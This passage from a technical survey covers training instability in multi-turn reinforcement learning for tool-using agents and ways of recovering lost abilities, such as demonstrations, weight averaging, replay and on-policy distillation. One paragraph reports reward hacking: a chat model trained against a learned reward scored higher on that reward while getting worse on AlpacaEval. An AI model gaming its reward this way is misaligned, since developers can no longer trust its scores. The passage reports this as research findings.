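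Averages and percentiles over a whole batch can miss large ratios in a small group of tokens. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 tokens, of which 600 follow a tool call. Of those 600, 50 have a ratio of 20, and every other token in the batch has a ratio of 1. The average absolute log-ratio is only 0.015, and its 95th percentile is 0 over the whole batch but 3.0 among the tokens after tool calls. The variance of the gradient depends on the squared ratios, and the 50 extreme tokens contribute two thirds of the sum of those squares.

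Microsoft suggests that tool results lead the agent into contexts where its earlier policy gave low probabilities to the text it now writes. These probabilities are the denominator of the ratio, so low values make the ratio large even after a modest update. Restricting the tools' outputs suppressed the growth, which supports this explanation.

Microsoft acknowledges that the experiments were small, short and qualitative. They show a pattern to look for, but not how large or frequent it is. The account also leaves unclear whether the denominator, called the "reference policy", is the policy that sampled the data or a frozen original model. If it is the frozen model, some of the growth could be ordinary drift during training.

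*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with Python. Single-turn training was smooth, but gradients spiked repeatedly during multi-turn training. After unusual tool output, the model's own text became less probable from turn to turn, and in one example the model ended up writing nonsense.

PPO's clipping sets no upper limit on the probability ratio of a token with a negative advantage. It applies to such a token only when the ratio falls below 0.8. Suppose the probability of an unlikely token from a failed attempt rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 because an earlier mini-batch strengthened similar text. Its ratio is now 10, so the next update penalises it with ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

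Removing the tokens with the highest ratios did not solve the problem. The best score on a 2024 mathematics competition was 26.3%, compared with 20.8% for unmodified multi-turn training. Xue and colleagues reached 50.5% by discarding every attempt that contained a "void turn", which is a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Stopping generation at a void turn but still training on the attempt gave only 26.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from not penalising the sound early turns of attempts that later broke down.

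### Which damage a limit can prevent

Limits on updates are best suited to preventing sudden structural collapse. In ARLArena, changing only which failed replies could contribute to an update largely prevented the loss of format and success. But a limit does not correct a training signal that consistently pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Hao and colleagues' tool-using agents still lost their format under plain GRPO, even though it clips updates. Negative credit for working tool calls, or the interference behind an entropy eruption, can cause damage over many updates that are each small enough to stay within the limit.

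Template collapse can develop gradually too. Reasoning about the kitchen can turn into a stock phrase over 200 updates without any token's ratio crossing a limit, because each new batch resets every ratio to about 1. Forgetting is even harder to prevent this way because the ratios, like a KL penalty, are computed only on text from training episodes.

How well a limit restrains actions that contradict the reasoning depends on how it groups tokens. Suppose a turn has 50 reasoning tokens with a ratio of 1 and a one-token command whose probability falls from 0.98 to 0.02. A token-level limit of 0.8 stops any further reduction. The geometric mean over the turn is 0.93, which is within SORL's limits, so the agent could reverse its response to the same reasoning without triggering them. The change would exceed GSPO's much narrower limits. None of these limits would prevent the same reversal if it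 were spread over many batches.

Limiting the size of each update also does not protect against a faulty reward. When Qi and colleagues used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward, the reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. The researchers identified this as reward hacking and reported results for the step-150 version, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO.

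## Recovering lost abilities with demonstrations and distillation

None of the preventive methods protects every ability, so developers also repair damaged models. The difficulty of a repair depends on whether training has destroyed an ability or only suppressed it. A suppressed ability remains in the weights, but the model no longer uses it when it should.

Hao and colleagues' collapsed tool-using model is a clear case of suppression, since it scored 0% in its usual format but close to its original score in another. The simulated robot that forgot the last steps of its task is nearer to destruction, because it ended up learning the task no faster than a robot trained from scratch. The amount of retraining needed is therefore a useful test, since an ability that returns after a little training probably survived in large part.

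### The Goedel Prover study

In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (April 2026), Chung, Lin and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers had created it by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples. The fine-tuned model made no valid tool calls on Lean problems, even when explicitly told to use a tool. On the single-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, accuracy fell from 89.4% before fine-tuning to 4.6% afterwards.

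To repair the model, the researchers needed examples of an agent that searches a library of theorems and then writes a working proof. Neither Qwen3-32B nor Goedel-Prover could do both well, so Qwen3-32B searched the library and Goedel-Prover wrote the final proof. The researchers kept only attempts whose proof passed Lean's check and used a retrieved theorem.

Fine-tuning on 100 of these traces raised BFCL accuracy to 83.8%, although BFCL's tools deal with things like weather and databases. On ProofNet, a set of 186 Lean problems, the number solved within 32 attempts rose from 40 to 48. Training on 1,000 or 18,000 traces did not improve BFCL accuracy further. Chung and colleagues argue that restoring a destroyed ability would have taken more data, and that the gains would not have transferred to unfamiliar tools.

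The evidence for suppression is good but not conclusive. The model went through the 100 traces 128 times, which is nearly as much training as one pass through the 18,000. The paper contrasts XML-style calls with BFCL's JSON, but its training prompt asks for a JSON object inside XML-style tags, so the training and test formats overlap more than the paper suggests. A capable language model might also learn a simple calling format quickly even if it had never known one. Training a model with no such prior knowledge on the same 100 traces would show how much of the recovery was relearning.

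The repaired model was also more likely than the original to call a tool when none of those available was relevant. It correctly refrained only 21.7% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3-32B. Every training trace contained a tool call, so the model had no examples of refraining.

Supervised training caused this damage, so the study is only indirectly relevant to online interaction. A later version of the model, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning on Lean problems, had a BFCL accuracy of 18.1%, so the reinforcement learning does not appear to have made the loss worse.

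### Averaging weights

Mixing the weights of the damaged model with those of the original is a repair that takes less compute. Chung and colleagues tried this in steps of 10%, from pure Goedel-Prover to pure Qwen3-32B. As Qwen3-32B's share grew, the mixed model regained the ability to call tools but became worse at proving theorems, and no mixture fully retained both abilities.

This happens because averaging shrinks useful and harmful changes together. Averaging may work better between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, because checkpoints from one run usually differ less from each other than a heavily specialised model differs from its original.

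### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its ordinary form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes replies to a set of prompts. To repair an ability, the prompts should exercise it.
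2. The teacher, which still has the ability, reads each reply. It writes nothing itself and only computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets an advantage that compares the two models' probabilities.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update trains the student with these advantages.
5. The updated student writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $s_t$ for the text before token $w_t$, the advantage is

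$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_T(w_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(w_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose a household agent reasons that it should go to the countertop, but its command sends it to the fridge. If the student gave "fridge" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the token's advantage is ln(0.03/0.6), or −3.00. If the student had written "countertop", which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.9, the advantage would have been +1.10. The method can therefore correct an action that contradicts the reasoning, whereas GRPO gives the whole attempt one score.

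This advantage, averaged over the student's own tokens, is the negative of KL(student ‖ teacher). Thinking Machines Lab points out that a program that already has a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to replace the reference model with the teacher. On-policy distillation is thus a KL penalty with no task reward that pulls the student toward a model whose behaviour is worth recovering.

The teacher's scores can also show where a mistake begins. In one example, the question involves ice cubes in a frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic, ignoring the fact that the ice melts. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that start the wrong lines of reasoning. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text.

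The teacher, like a reward, can directly reinforce only behaviour the student still produces. Training on demonstrations, such as the Lean traces, can make a lost behaviour common enough for distillation to refine.

The teacher should also be closely related to the student. In *MOPD* (2026), training was smooth with teachers of the same origin as the student but became progressively unstable with external teachers. One version collapsed around update 18 with an external teacher and scored 0.94% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 51.77% with a related teacher. An earlier checkpoint of the student is therefore a convenient choice.

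### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old data into new training so that the model keeps training on what it might forget. Thinking Machines Lab compared replay with distillation in a model learning the contents of internal company documents. The figures are percentages.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
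| 70% documents, 30% chat replies | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Replaying chat replies written by the original Qwen3-8B prevented most of the loss, but no proportion of chat data preserved the full score, and even training on chat data alone lowered it. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest fixed, also failed to prevent forgetting, and with it the model learned less about the company.

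A model can get worse by training on its own replies. The laboratory attributes this to small differences between any finite batch and the model's full distribution, which cause the first update to shift the model slightly. Later updates then train on replies from an earlier version of the model. This explanation is consistent with the performance losses from Self-SFT in *Retaining by Doing*, which also trained on stored replies. On-policy distillation avoids the problem by sampling new replies for every update while the teacher stays fixed.

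The final row of the table shows the result of using the original model as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the company. The student regained most of its ability to follow instructions, and its knowledge of the company also improved. As in the Goedel Prover study, supervised training had caused the original damage.

### Tasks solved and lost within one run

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also lose the ability to solve particular tasks while its average score rises. Bian, Gong and colleagues measured this in *Agentic-OPD* (November 2026), using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answered HotpotQA questions with a search tool. They trained it with GRPO for 500 updates, saved a checkpoint every five, and tested all 100 checkpoints on the same held-out questions. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

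Agentic-OPD starts the student from the checkpoint with the best validation score and uses all the saved checkpoints as possible teachers. Most of these are worse than the student overall, so the method needs a way to choose a teacher and identify where its guidance is reliable.

Highest Coverage Next (HCN) picks as teacher the checkpoint that solves the most validation tasks the student currently fails. After a set number of updates, it tests the student again and picks a new teacher by the same rule, which may be the same checkpoint. Tasks that neither the student nor the current teacher could solve gain weight in the next choice, up to a limit.

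Suppose checkpoint A solves five tasks that the student fails, and checkpoint B solves four others. Each task starts with a weight of 1, so A scores 5, B scores 4, and A teaches first. If the student then learns three of A's tasks, A's score drops to 2. If the weight of each of B's tasks has risen to 1.5, B's score is 6, and B teaches next.

To decide where to trust the teacher, Locality-Aware Distillation (LAD) has the student and the teacher attempt each training problem several times. It keeps only the student's failed attempts on problems that the teacher solves more often than the student. The teacher then scores the tokens that the student wrote in these attempts, but not the search results. For example, if the student succeeds in two of eight attempts and the teacher in five, LAD trains on the student's six failures.

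This filter can pass problems on which the teacher has no real advantage. If both models have a true success rate of 50% on a problem, the teacher will win a comparison over eight attempts each about 40% of the time by luck. The harm should be limited, since the teacher is no worse than the student on such a problem.

On seven search benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 3B Qwen2.5 model, from 38.8% to 46.2% for a 7B Qwen2.5 model, and from 47.8% to 50.4% for a 4B Qwen3 model. The 7B model's gain of 7.4 points may partly reflect a weak starting run. After GRPO, it scored 29.9% on one benchmark, below the 3B model's 35.8%, and distillation then raised its score to 41.1%.

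The method also helped the 3-billion-parameter model on tasks other than search. Its success rate rose from 88.5% to 91.0% in ALFWorld and from 63.0% to 66.0% in WebShop, and its accuracy in mathematics with Python rose from 26.1% to 32.1%. However, its success rate at heating objects in ALFWorld fell from 96% to 92%.

Bian and colleagues also compared ways of reusing checkpoints from a single run. The table shows percentage accuracy on the Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA datasets.

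| Method | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best GRPO checkpoint | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| Plain average of checkpoint weights | 42.5 | 35.1 |
| DARE-TIES, the best merging method without further training | 43.7 | 36.2 |
| Temporal Sampling, which draws answers from several checkpoints | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| GTR-Turbo, which combines merging with more reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 37.4 |
| Agentic-OPD | 45.4 | 37.9 |
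| Agentic-OPD with randomly chosen teachers | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| Agentic-OPD without LAD | 42.7 | 35.3 |

Averaging did no harm here, unlike in Goedel-Prover, but it helped little. Without LAD, distillation lost most of its benefit, so imitating an older checkpoint everywhere is not a good strategy. The lead over GTR-Turbo was narrow, so it is unclear how much the choice of individual teachers matters compared with further training in general.

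### How much of the gap is chance

Much of the difference between 2,808 and 4,553 tasks could be random variation rather than forgetting. Bian and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, which removes randomness from sampling, but the weights still change between checkpoints. A tiny change can reverse a close choice between two tokens, alter a search query and change the answer.

Among 100 checkpoints, three can easily solve a question by chance. If every checkpoint has an independent 5% chance of solving a question, there is an 88% chance that at least three will solve it, but the final checkpoint will usually fail. A run with 2,703 questions that every checkpoint solves and 2,098 questions of this kind would be expected to produce both reported figures without any forgetting. Real checkpoints are not independent, so this calculation shows only that the counts alone cannot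 establish a loss of ability.

Earlier results on mathematics and science questions suggest the same thing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, tested eight checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one did not. These made up 15.8% of MATH-500, 19.0% of OlympiadBench and 40.9% of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The apparent forgetting was greatest on the test where a lucky guess is most likely. Eight random guesses among four options have a 90% chance of including at least one correct answer.

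The same researchers found better evidence that the checkpoints really differ by comparing 64 attempts from the final checkpoint with 64 attempts spread over all eight. Both sets have the same number of attempts, so they benefit equally from luck. Spreading the attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics competition, 13 on another and 4 on a third. The 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems.

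Agentic-OPD's own recovery is hard to distinguish from chance when measured question by question. In one analysis of 2,000 validation questions, the student regained 60 and lost 45. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six. The researchers had also selected this version of the student by its score on the same questions.

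The separate test sets provide firmer evidence of improvement, since accuracy rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. But they do not show that the models had recovered skills they once lost. Sampling many answers to each question from every checkpoint would help to distinguish lasting losses from answers that had only ever been correct by chance.

### Distillation between training stages

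Several laboratories use distillation to restore abilities that models lose when trained in stages. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that optimising for one objective after another can steadily erode earlier abilities. Its developers had dropped the KL penalty, and they ended training with on-policy distillation. They used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, on prompts from those stages. Because the teacher supplies the advantage, the student needs only one attempt per prompt instead of a group of attempts.

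*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a model from NVIDIA, places distillation between stages of reinforcement learning. Training on human preferences can weaken instruction following, and reinforcement learning had shortened the model's reasoning, which can harm mathematics. The mathematics teacher was therefore the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. Two other checkpoints served as teachers for human preferences and for a mixture of other skills, including tool use. Distillation usually converged within 40 to 50 updates. The developers then resumed reinforcement learning, ending with software tasks.

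*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse. The model's developers trained specialised teachers and distilled them into one model, rather than merging the teachers' weights or training on stored examples. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses a similar distillation stage. The survey describes the kind of teacher used for GLM-5 as "a memory of a previous training stage".

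Distillation can leave recovery incomplete because it acts mainly on the abilities its prompts exercise. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, tried to restore the general abilities of two specialised models with public prompts because they did not have the original training data. Specialising in role-play had lowered one model's average on general tests from 53.4 to 30.9, and ordinary distillation from two teachers raised it to 43.8.

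The updates that restored general ability often conflicted with those that preserved the speciality. Chen and colleagues therefore alternated three restoring updates with one preserving update, and concentrated on replies where student and teacher differed most. This raised the role-play model's average to 49.1. A medical model, whose specialisation had included reinforcement learning, recovered less. Its IFEval score had fallen from 84.7 to 49.0 and rose only to 59.9.

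Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that a student can match its teachers on the training tasks and still fall short elsewhere. Their student models for mathematics reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on familiar benchmarks, but scored 2% to 16% below the original model on harder, unfamiliar ones. Selection partly explains the size of this loss, because a benchmark counted as unfamiliar only if at least one teacher scored at most 97% of what the original model did.

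A useful remedy combines replay with distillation by adding prompts from other areas to the training and having the original model score the student's replies to them. When coding prompts were added, a student distilled on school mathematics scored 67.5% on a 2025 competition, compared with 60.8% without them and 65.8% for the original model. It lost just 0.18 points on school mathematics, but its scores improved on only five of the eight tests outside the training task.

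### The cost of recovery and prevention

When a suitable teacher already exists, distillation can recover lost abilities with little compute. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the two stages of reinforcement learning before distillation took about 250 updates with 2,048 replies each, or roughly 510,000 replies. Fifty distillation updates with 512 replies each use about 26,000. Thinking Machines Lab found that distilling a model trained by reinforcement learning back into its starting model took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning.

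These savings don't include the training needed to produce the teacher. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that distillation reached 85.5 on a test of difficult requests in 52 updates, while training on human preferences reached 80.7 in 160. But one of the teachers had already been trained on human preferences. When the aim is to restore an old skill, this matters less, because the teacher is a checkpoint the developers already have.

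Agentic-OPD needs more compute because it discards most of what it generates. If 10% of the student's attempts pass its filters, it generates an average of 20 attempts for each one used in training, ten by the student (including the one used) and ten by the teacher. It also has to test every saved checkpoint on the validation tasks. Collecting demonstrations can also take a lot of work. The 100 Lean traces came from a pool of 18,000, which the researchers had filtered from attempts at about 250,000 problems.

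Preventing the loss of abilities takes resources throughout the training run. A KL penalty requires the reference model to score every reply, as a teacher does in distillation, and it can slow learning. Replay uses part of the training for old material. In the company-document experiment, mixing in 30% chat data reduced the knowledge score from 43% to 36%, and later distillation recovered most of that difference. Alternating demonstrations with reinforcement learning, as Hao and colleagues did, and teaching rules in advance, as Poolside did, also require suitable data before the damage is visible.

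Developers can direct recovery at losses they have measured, but they have to notice those losses and have a checkpoint from before them. Recovery also doesn't make up for what the agent failed to learn in the meantime. If an agent's tool calls break at update 100, it gathers little useful experience over the next 400 updates, and its earlier checkpoints don't contain what it would have learned in that period.
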